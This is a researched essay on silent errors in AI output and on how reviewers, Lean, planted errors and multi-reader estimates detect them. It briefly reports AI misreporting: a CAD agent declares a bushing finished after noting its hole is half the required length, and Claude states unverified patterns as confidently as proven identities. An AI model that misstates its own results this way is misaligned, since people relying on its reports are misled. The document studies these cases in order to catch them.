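The silent failures in *Done Is Not Correct* also occurred naturally. Four models designed 13 mechanical parts from written descriptions, making three attempts at each part, for a total of 156 attempts per way of working. When the models wrote the design in one go, they declared the part finished in 153 attempts. In 22 (14%), the part was a valid solid that looked fine on screen but failed at least one requirement.

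In a second set-up, software measured each version of the part, and the agent had to see the final version's measurements before it could declare the part finished. This cut the silent failures to 5. There were 14 when agents received the same measurements but could declare a part finished without seeing those of the final version. The difference between 14 and 5 could just barely be due to chance. But the share of "finished" parts that were right rose from 68% under the looser rule to 96% under the stricter one, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

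The errors were mostly inside the parts. One plate needed four holes all the way through its 8 mm thickness, but the agent made them 5 mm deep. The plate looks correct from above, and the original grading program passed it because it didn't measure hole depth. The revised program measured the depth of each hole and added checks on the part's volume and centre of mass. These checks help because they overlap with the other measurements. For example, a hole that stops short leaves extra metal, so the error can also show up in the volume. The changes exposed the 17 silent failures that the original grading had missed.

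A measurement helps only if someone acts on it. In one attempt, the hole through a 30 mm bushing stopped after 15 mm. The agent received that measurement and noted in its last message that the hole was half the required length, but still declared the part finished.

Some of the failures are debatable. An engineer on the research team regraded 81 parts without seeing the program's verdicts. The description of one part, an angle bracket, allowed two readings, and the engineer passed 9 of the 13 brackets that the program had counted as silent failures. For the other parts, the engineer disagreed with only 3 of the program's 18 silent-failure verdicts. Without the bracket, the rate of silent failures was 11% for designs written in one go and 1.4% with compulsory measurement, so the benefit of measurement doesn't depend on how the bracket is graded.

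### Shopping agents with corrupted tool results

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted errors in recorded runs of nine e-commerce processes, such as choosing products or topics to recommend. They picked 167 points at which a tool had returned a value that mattered later. Ten models then took over from each point in three versions of the run, in which the tool had returned the correct value, an obvious failure, or a plausible wrong value with no warning. In one example, a user who watches local football gets the label "blockchain" because one of the videos mentioned it.

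| What the tool returned | Tasks completed correctly, by model | Runs in which the agent noticed a problem, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 72% to 83% | – |
| Obvious failure | 51% to 56% | 47% to 59% |
| Plausible wrong value | 28% to 40% | 21% to 34% |

The wrong values roughly halved the success rate, and every model handled obvious failures better. Agents in Kraishan's experiment noticed plausible wrong values more often than those Zhang and colleagues tested, but they also raised many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also counted an error as noticed only if the agent identified it and took some step to deal with it.

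Agents noticed wrong numbers more often than any other kind of error, in 34% of runs, but still completed only 22% of those tasks. Calling the tool again would normally have solved the problem, because Zhang and colleagues had set repeated calls to return the correct value, but agents did this in only 147 of a possible 1,670 runs. About a third of the runs in which agents noticed a problem and called the tool again still failed. In one of these, the agent recovered the correct times of a set of comments and used them in its next step, but then changed its definition of the period in question and picked the wrong comment.

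Zhang and colleagues also told three models to treat every tool result as unreliable and consider whether to verify it. The models detected more errors and repeated more calls, but their success rates rose only a little, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise.

Zhang and colleagues planted the errors, so these figures show what agents do after a tool returns a wrong value, but not how often tools do so. They also chose plausible errors that would affect the answer, so an average natural error might do less damage. On the other hand, a tool with a natural fault may well return the same wrong value when the agent calls it again.

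### How a wrong figure spreads

A wrong value does more damage when later steps use it. Suppose the AI's table lists the northern region's delivery costs as £48,100 instead of £41,800, and the region had 5,500 deliveries. The report then gives a cost of £8.75 per delivery, when the true figure is £7.60. Another carrier charges £8, so the report recommends switching to save £4,100 a quarter, but switching would cost the firm an extra £2,200.

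Every step after the copying error is correct. The cost per delivery follows from the table, the saving from the cost per delivery, and the recommendation from the saving. A reviewer who compares these figures with one another will find them consistent, and each comparison will make the report more convincing to her.

The error appears a quarter later, when the delivery bill has gone up instead of down. The finance department will probably start with the new carrier's invoices, which are correct. To find the cause, somebody has to trace the promised saving back to the cost per delivery, then to the table, and finally to the ledger. This resembles the search for the discount fault in the website's code, except that the report has no stored values to inspect at each step unless somebody kept the AI's working.

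A wrong value can also be harmless. If the AI had written £43,000 for the north, the cost per delivery would have been £7.82, still below £8, and the recommendation would have been to keep the carrier. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the wrong tool result changed an average viewing time, but the correct and incorrect values were both between 64 and 77 seconds, above the 60-second threshold that decided the outcome. An AI judge estimated that about a third of the planted number errors would have made no difference to the business result.

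Agents in the same experiment noticed 26% of the errors near the start of a process and 12% of those near the end. Yet they completed only 31% of the tasks with an early error, compared with 40% of those with a late one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an early error is easier to notice because the agent has less history to read, but that it can disrupt more of the steps that follow. Only 13 of the 167 errors came late, so the comparison is rough.

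Spreadsheet researchers usually count an error once, in the cell where it began, however many other cells it makes wrong. Aurigemma and Panko call this the "original sin" method. The resulting low error rate per cell can be misleading about the final result. In 14 laboratory studies that Panko collected, people made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. If errors occur independently and none cancel out, a result that depends on 25 such cells has a 63% chance of being wrong, and one that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance. A review that removes 60% of the errors, the average in the inspection experiments, lowers these chances to about 32% and 79%.

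An analyst who finds the original error must also correct everything derived from it. Correcting £48,100 in a spreadsheet with working formulas updates everything that depends on it, but in a report that an AI wrote as text, the £8.75, the £4,100 and the recommendation stay the same until somebody changes them. If the analyst corrects only the table, the report becomes inconsistent, and a reader who divides £41,800 by 5,500 can see that something is wrong.

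## Mistaken reasoning in arguments and proofs

The reasoning in an argument can be wrong even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an AI-written report for a furniture chain states that every late delivery last week left from the northern depot, that Mrs Shah's wardrobe left from there, and that it was therefore late. The first two statements match the records, but the third doesn't follow, because the depot may also have sent deliveries that arrived on time. If the wardrobe was in fact late, a colleague who checks each statement against the records will find no error, but the same reasoning may give a false result for the next customer.

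In a well-known arithmetic example, someone simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. The method is invalid, though, since it would also turn 26/63 into 2/3.

A reader can catch a wrong figure by checking a ledger, or an invented citation by searching a library catalogue, but a bad inference may not conflict with any record. To find it, the reader has to check whether each step's conclusion could be false even if its premises were true, which takes time and some knowledge of the subject.

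### Checking the answer or checking the steps

Anagrams can be hard to find but are easy to check. If a model gives "orchestra" as an anagram of "carthorse", a reader can cross off the letters in a few seconds without knowing how the model found it. To check a claim that "carthorse" has no other one-word anagram, the reader has to search a dictionary or examine the model's argument that no other word exists. A mathematical theorem usually covers infinitely many cases, so nobody can try them all and the reader has to examine the proof.

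When an answer can't be tested quickly, the length of the argument matters a great deal. If each step in a 50-step derivation has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole derivation has about a 61% chance of being right (0.99^50). To raise that to 95%, each step would need about a 99.9% chance. Real steps are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a definition will probably make mistakes in several of the steps that use it.

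Now suppose that a 64-step derivation ends in a result that the reader knows is wrong, and that she can test the intermediate results. She tests the result of step 32. If it is right, the error comes later, and if it is wrong, the error is in the first half. Each test halves the number of steps left, so six tests locate the first wrong one. (This assumes that the results stay wrong after the first bad step. If a later step happens to cancel the error, she will still find a bad step, but maybe not the first.)

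If a reader checking a 64-step derivation doesn't know whether the result is wrong and can't test it, she must read every step, which takes more than two hours at two minutes each. She can stop early only if she finds a wrong step, so a correct derivation takes the longest to check.

### Slips and mistakes

Researchers who study human error distinguish a *slip*, in which a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, from a *mistake*, in which she correctly carries out a wrong plan. A slip is usually easier to notice because it can be compared with what the writer intended or with a known rule. Someone who meant to type a plus sign can see that she typed a minus sign, and a reader who knows how to multiply out brackets can see that a line does it wrongly. To find a mistake, a reader has to question the plan itself, because every line does what its writer intended.

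In the student spreadsheets that Aurigemma and Panko studied, inspectors likewise missed a larger share of the planning errors than of the execution errors. The free-delivery recommendation in the analyst's first report is also a mistake in this sense, because its arithmetic is correct but the comparison behind it is bad.

### Working with a model on mathematics

In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had people with a wide range of mathematical experience use three early models to help them prove undergraduate-level theorems. The participants rated the models' responses in 261 interactions for correctness and helpfulness, each from 0 to 6. The two ratings tended to rise together, but one response scored 2 for correctness because it had several critical errors and 4 for helpfulness because it outlined a correct proof and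 named a useful theorem. Such a response is useful only to someone who can repair the proof.

The correctness scores also depend on what the participants noticed, so a response with a subtle error they missed would have scored too high. One of the experts who tried GPT-4 found that it often failed at high-school algebra. Models have improved greatly since then, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

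Between June and August 2026, Padhi worked with Anthropic's Claude on a collection of challenge problems, and reports solving five of them in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026). Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code. Padhi, whose mathematical training was one university course in calculus, chose the problems, ran the computations and insisted on checks.

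Padhi describes the model's typical failure as "fluent, plausible, incorrect output". In one case, a sign error corrupted two days of work, and a formula with the wrong sign looks as orderly as the correct one. Padhi recognised the error when a discrepancy was exactly twice a known term, as a reversed sign would produce.

Errors wasted the most effort when Padhi put off a check, because later work built on the wrong result and the contradiction appeared far from its cause. Padhi's remedy was to compare results as early as possible with values already established by other methods. In one problem, Claude had simplified the question five times in a row, and each version had passed a check only against the one before. A 20-line script then compared the final result with seven known values, and all seven agreed. This tested all five steps at once, since an error in any of them would probably have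 changed at least one value.

A test like this checks the answer, not the steps, so it can't replace a proof. One pattern in the project held for five consecutive values and failed at the sixth. Claude reported patterns that had held for five values with the same confidence as identities it had verified algebraically.

Padhi also lost time on searches that found no solution. An empty result could mean that the program had searched too narrow a range, which called for a wider search, or that the problem was set up in a way that could not contain the answer, which called for a new plan. To distinguish the two, Padhi had the program report how many candidates it found before it compared them with the data. The range was too narrow if there were no candidates, and the plan was wrong if there were some but they all failed the comparison.

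This is one person's account, with no record of total hours or comparison with work done without the checks. Padhi's judgement that Claude alone would have produced a confident and substantially incorrect document is believable but untested.

### The expert time it takes to check every step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, recorded how long it took to check model solutions step by step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests, and annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled all 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The work took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution, even though the annotators had the official solutions in front of them. (The total appears to include several rounds of review, so a single reading would take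 less time.)

A step counted as wrong if it contained an error, lacked proper support or relied on an earlier error. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were right throughout. Even fewer would have been right if errors were independent, since nine steps that each had a 58% chance of being right would all be right less than 1% of the time. Instead, wrong steps came in runs, because an error makes the steps that depend on it wrong too. Errors also tended to appear after a few correct steps, so a reader who checked only the opening would overestimate the solution.

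Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as checkers. The weaker ones accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 did best, but it was better at judging whether a whole solution was right (90%) than at locating the first wrong step (71%). Both of these scores average its success on correct and faulty solutions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

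Research problems, unlike contest problems, often have no official solution, and without one even the people who produce a proof may misjudge it. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and temporarily kept the answers secret. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it said it had initially thought its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but had changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some of the AI solutions they received nearly impossible to vet.

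*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, for which the organisers recruited 30 expert referees. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems, and two or three referees read each solution. The editors passed 17 solutions as flawless or in need of minor revisions, asked for major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. The paper doesn't give the total time spent, but the referees met for two days. If each worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours, or about 12 per solution, on texts of at most 12 pages. One of the systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had produced its ten solutions for $117.

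The solutions tended to explain routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, sometimes saying that it followed from "standard arguments". This makes spot checks unreliable. If one of 50 steps is wrong, a reader who checks 10 at random has only a 20% chance of including it. She would do better to start with the steps that have the least explanation.

One rejected proof used a result that holds "almost everywhere" (with exceptions too few to affect a probability) as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. Another proof cited a theorem that was practically the statement to be proved, attributing it to an earlier paper by the person who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper didn't contain the theorem. A third proof presented as known a fact that the referees thought was probably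 true but could not find in the literature. They spent a lot of time discussing how to prove it.

A wrong figure usually takes longer to find than to correct, but that isn't always true of an error in a proof. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair a solution whose basic approach was right.

The referees found some failures much more easily. Two solutions were attempts to prove a false statement, an error that is obvious to anyone who knows the right answer. At least five of the rejected solutions contained a statement that they were incomplete, although one of these then continued as if it were complete. The only problem on which all four systems passed could be settled with a counterexample. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, so the referees had less to check, although they still had to confirm that each example was an exception.

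Experts also disagree about proofs. In *First Proof Second Batch*, one referee sometimes called a solution flawless while another asked for revisions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to build a test for AI checkers. It left out one system's solutions, which left 29, and kept only those on which the referees agreed. The resulting test has 16 proofs containing 24 errors.

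In its third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to give no answer when they couldn't find a correct one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems for $36, and the best system solved 9 for $1,888. Thirty reviewers again met for two days. OpenAI's price for ten attempts had fallen by more than two-thirds in four months, but there is no sign that the time experts need to check them has fallen similarly.

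### What Lean checks

A proof assistant can check the steps of a proof in place of a human reader. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and software checks that every step follows from what came before. An invalid step produces an error message, so a mistake that a referee might have missed becomes visible. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", which lets the rest of the proof compile with a warning, and anyone can find the gap by searching for the word. Quartz (2026) reports that ten formal proofs OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no such gaps.

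The software doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people wanted. Suppose somebody wants to prove Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

| What the file states | What happens |
|---|---|
| The theorem, but without the word "positive" | The statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so no valid proof exists |
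| The theorem for n greater than 3 | A correct proof passes, but it leaves out cubes |
| The theorem for n greater than 2 and less than 2 | A one-line proof passes, because no such n exists |

If the statement claims too much, the author will usually find out because she can't finish the proof, but she gets no error message if it claims too little. A wrong definition can also go unnoticed, since a theorem about "prime numbers" is about whatever the file defines as prime. The reader therefore still has to check the statement and the definitions it uses. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* treats checking the statement as a separate task, and tests whether a model can tell if the statement in a proof matches the original problem.

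### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the model had attempted, and that 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof.

One of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and its proof takes 199 pages. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Leech and colleagues think it is unlikely to be misleading. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read those nine lines and the definitions they use,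 though she would need the paper to learn why.

Other statements may need more work. Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The first serious errors came to light in three OpenAI manuscripts that, as the blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*, had no Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew them less than 24 hours after their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones. A formal proof with the same error would almost certainly have failed to compile.

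OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would reveal a faulty proof, but not a wrong citation or a formal statement that leaves out part of the problem.

These 17 manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the release, but they are only the ones people found in the first few days. At 12 expert hours per manuscript, the rough figure for First Proof's second round, reviewing the whole release would take nearly 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Many of the papers would take longer, since First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time for an average result.

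Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports several mathematicians' views of the 700 AI mathematical works OpenAI published. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. An expert who can't follow a proof can't confirm it by reading, even if it is correct.

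Infobae's late-November article still mentions only three withdrawals. But that number comes from a Scientific American report published two days after the release, so it doesn't show that later checkers found nothing more.

Some of the papers also depend on one another. One 62-page paper gives the model's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which is whether any procedure can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed. If each of the three papers had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%. A referee who found no error in the 62 pages would still have to check the other two papers.

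## How many errors reviewers miss, and how to estimate the rest

A firm can't tell how well its staff check AI output just by counting the errors they report, because the count leaves out the errors they missed. If a reviewer reports ten errors in a month, the output may have contained only those ten, or it may have contained 50.

The number of errors found can depend almost entirely on the reviewer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put 180 errors into machine-learning papers and had several AI systems review them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in a structured set-up, found 81% of the errors (about 146), while two openly downloadable models tuned for reviewing such papers each found less than 3% (at most five).

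Error counts also depend on reviewers' standards. *One note in three* (2026) discusses audits of AI scribes, which write up medical consultations. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in these audits. Some of that spread may come from differences between the scribes and some from how strict the reviewers were, but the four audits that the paper compares directly don't report how much the reviewers' standards affected the counts.

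The number of errors a reviewer logs can rise even as the AI makes fewer. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors a month and the reviewer finds 20% of them, so she logs 10. If the AI improves to 30 errors a month and the reviewer, with better training, finds 60% of them, she logs 18.

### Using planted errors to measure detection

Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds measures detection probability directly. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used this method on an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The system flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them. It also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted. If it finds natural mistakes at the same rate, the 60 papers contain about 438 (263/0.6), or about seven per paper, compared with the roughly four per paper that were confirmed.

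With 90 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 70% from sampling error alone, which puts the total between roughly 375 and 535. If a firm planted only 20 errors and a reviewer found 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The bigger worry is that natural mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. If the system caught only 30% of the natural mistakes, the papers would contain nearly 880.

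The same detection rate can also leave very different risks. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for answers that a firm releases without review:

error rate among unreviewed answers = π(1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here π is the share of all answers that are wrong, b is the share of all answers that the firm reviews, and R is the share of the wrong answers that are in the reviewed part. If 5% of all answers are wrong, and the firm reviews 20% of answers, which contain 60% of the wrong ones, then 2.5% of the unreviewed answers are wrong. If 20% of all answers are wrong, and b and R stay the same, then 10% of the unreviewed answers are wrong.

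### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Biro and colleagues tested doctors with planted errors in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary-care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a significant error. One draft misspelt the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

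PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the errors in four AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the child's condition. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, although 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

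Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 failed to deal with each error properly, so at least four doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as evidence of careful checking would overestimate how many errors its doctors caught.

Medical Economics doesn't give the time per draft, so we can get a detection probability from the result but not a finding rate. In a real clinic, doctors would presumably take more care than they did with fictitious patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were faulty, and Biro and colleagues suspected that even this left enough good drafts to make the doctors less alert. If errors are rarer in practice, doctors could be even less alert.

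*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each, whereas AI judges are especially bad at noticing omissions. Four errors are too few to show that people don't share this weakness. The doctors could also compare the draft with the patient's message, which makes an omission easier to notice than, say, a cost left out of a budget.

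### OpenAI's planted bugs and later AI reviewers

OpenAI had run a larger experiment of this kind on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

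They still caught far fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because of gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example) and the difficulty of the bugs. But CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

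A separate test used ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When a critic model flagged a problem in such an answer, a contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading a critique from the effect of the critic selecting the answers.

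AI reviewers have since gone from checking short pieces of code to checking whole research papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

Detection also depends on the instructions and the kind of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) gave two models manuscripts containing 145 known errors. One of them, Mistral's Pixtral-Large, found 14% to 18% when asked for an ordinary review and 25% when told to verify the content. With the ordinary instructions, it found about 70% of invalid statistical claims and misreported p-values, but neither model found any case in which the text reversed a trend, a failure that would not be visible in an average over all kinds of error.

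### Why planted errors may be easier or harder to find

McAleese and colleagues also had a set of natural bugs, which earlier contractors had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average, partly because the contractors who planted them were supposed to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. But the natural bugs were also an unusually easy sample, since a person had already caught every one of them. A test built from a log of found errors is biased toward easy errors in the same way.

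Planted errors can also be too easy to find because they conflict with the rest of the report. If somebody changes £41,800 to £48,100 in a finished report, the new figure will conflict with the total and the cost per delivery, which were calculated from the old one. When an AI makes the mistake, it may calculate everything else from the wrong figure, as it did in the analyst's report, so nothing conflicts. A firm can make its planted errors more realistic by recalculating whatever depends on them. Planting a bad inference that the rest of the argument supports is harder, and nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of.

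In the student spreadsheets that Aurigemma and Panko studied, inspectors found natural errors about as often as others had found planted ones. This is some evidence that planted errors can help estimate how many natural errors reviewers miss, but it may not apply to AI output. Litvak also says it is unknown how planted errors compare with those in real papers.

### Two readers and the errors neither found

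The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives another estimate, without planted errors. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, considered two people who read the same proofs independently. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 20 errors are found by both. The second reader found 20 of the first reader's 30, so she seems to find about two-thirds of all errors. If her 24 are two-thirds of the total, the total is 36. Together the readers found 34 (30 + 24 − 20), which leaves an estimated two errors that both missed.

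In general, if the readers find A and B errors with C in common, the estimates are

total = AB/C

errors left = (A − C)(B − C)/C

Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the method back at least to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar, and demographers use it to estimate the number of events such as births and deaths. The formula divides by C, the number of errors the readers found in common, so it fails when C is zero. Cut the Knot gives a variant that divides by C + 1 instead.

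The errors the first reader finds serve as planted errors for the second. They have the advantage of being natural, but at least one person saw them. Suppose the text contains ten more errors that look like correct work to both readers. A, B and C don't change, so the estimate is still 36 when the true total is 46, and 12 errors remain instead of two. The overlap contains no information about those ten errors, which form the floor in the cost model.

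Errors that are hard to see, but not invisible, can also make the estimate too low. Suppose a report has 20 obvious errors and 20 that look plausible, and each of two readers has a 90% chance of finding each obvious error and a 20% chance of finding each plausible one. On average, each reader finds 22 errors, 17 of which the other also finds. The total estimated from that overlap is about 28, but the true total is 40. Agreement on the obvious errors makes both readers look more thorough than they are.

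In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) had AI models review 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors, so the results can be used to test the formula against a known total. In one comparison, between Anthropic's Claude in a new session and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one model found 56 errors and the other 64, with 35 in common. The two-reader formula, which Song didn't apply, gives a total of about 102.

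| Case | True total | Found by either reader | Estimated left | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent readers, equally visible errors | 36 | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, plus ten errors invisible to both | 46 | 34 | 2 | 12 |
| 20 obvious errors and 20 plausible ones | 40 | 27 | 1.5 | 13 |
| Two AI reviewers in Song's experiment | 150 | 85 | 17 | 65 |

So the formula's estimate would have left out nearly three-quarters of the errors that remained. Reviewers may have caught some of these errors without getting credit, because a program matched their comments to the planted errors by location and keywords, and could have rejected a correct comment that used unexpected words. Two reviews by the same model overlapped more than reviews by different models, which would usually make the estimate worse. Two Claude reviews also caught fewer of the errors (42.7%) than a Claude review and a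 GPT-5.4 review together (56.7%). But two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability and not from using two different models.

Polya called independence an essential assumption. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) supplies a rigorous theorem behind the estimate, but it needs independence too.

Having more readers improves the estimate when errors differ in visibility. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that software testers use to estimate how many bugs there are, some of which let the chance of detection vary from bug to bug. A simple one, the jackknife, estimates how many errors everyone missed from the number that only one reader found. With four readers, it adds three-quarters of that number to the total found. In the example with 20 obvious and 20 plausible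 errors, four readers would find about 32, including about eight that only one of them found. The estimate is then 38, close to the true 40. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says suitable estimates need at least four inspectors, which is a lot of people for one report.

Extra readers don't help with an error that none of them can see. Every system in Litvak's experiment missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions that Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Anyone who estimated the total number of errors from the overlap between the systems' findings would have had no evidence of these seven.

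### Programs that disagree

A firm can look for errors in code by generating the same program several times and comparing the results. Suppose the furniture chain asks a model for ten versions of its discount function and runs each on the £50 lamp and the £20 cushion. If six versions return £63 and four return £65, the firm knows that at least four are wrong, even if it doesn't know the correct amount.

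*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) defines incoherence as the chance that two independently generated programs give different outputs for the same input. The outputs can differ only if at least one is wrong, so incoherence is at most twice the error rate. In the example, two versions drawn at random (with repeats allowed) differ 48% of the time, so the error rate on this basket is at least 24%. If £63 is correct, the actual rate is 40%.

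Researchers tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, using ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between the programs exposed 69% of the tasks on which a model made errors in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. When all the programs agreed, they were still wrong on an average of 19% of inputs in MBPP and 5% in HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks. Agreement is therefore some evidence that a program is right, but not enough to replace a test with a known answer.

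Generating more programs per task exposes more faulty tasks, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72%, and 50 exposed 81%. The cost of generating programs for the whole collection rose from about $2 to $9 and then $44.

Valentin and colleagues report no false positives, which follows from the definition if each task has exactly one right answer for every input. If a task is ambiguous, two reasonable programs can disagree. Even when a task is unambiguous, disagreement proves only that the model sometimes gets it wrong, and the program the firm uses may be correct.

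The method can't detect an error that every sample shares. If the model applies "10% off from £40" to individual items every time, all ten programs return £65. Using different models may help, but they share mistakes too. Song cites work by Kim and others on one leaderboard, where two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time.

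### How long silent failures lasted in one system

Experiments like these measure whether a reviewer finds an error during a review. In a running system, an error can also persist for weeks before anyone notices it. Wu recorded how long it took someone to notice each of the personal-assistant agent's 22 incidents from April to June 2026, and sorted them by how the error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Time undetected | Example |
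|---|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the development one | 1 | Hours to weeks | A malformed character stopped a monitoring script for 7 days |
| The design relied on a false assumption | 4 | Days | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for 5 days |
| Software discarded an error or its cause | 5 | Hours to days | A daily digest failed for two days with a message that didn't mention the exhausted quota behind it |
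| A model or program turned bad input into a plausible output | 4 | Hours to days | A digest announced a software release that never happened |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | Up to 60 days | Backups to an external disk failed |

Wu gives the overall range as 13 hours to 60 days, but the paper also describes a nine-hour outage. In the 13-hour case, the agent wrote a note in a file that the system reserved for another purpose. As a result, the agent answered every message with a code that the software deleted, so the user received nothing.

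The 60 days of failed backups appear to include several weeks in which the operators knew about the problem and were looking for its cause, so the failure probably went unnoticed for less than 60 days. The computer's security settings were also blocking their diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the operators took to mean nothing was wrong. In general, Wu estimates that detecting silent failures took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing them.

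People found most of the failures by reading the output, so the operators eventually set aside 30 minutes a week to read it as a user would. They continued to find more failures this way than through automated checks. Wu warns that the 70% share found by reading may reflect an unusually attentive operator, and gives no exact shares for the other ways of finding failures.

Wu also examined whether the automated checks existing at the time could have caught the first 15 incidents. They would have fully caught none, though they might have given a partial warning for two. With the checks the operators added afterwards, the system could block at least half of a recurrence in 13 of the 15. A test made only of past failures would therefore have given the new checks a high score without showing whether they could catch an unfamiliar failure.

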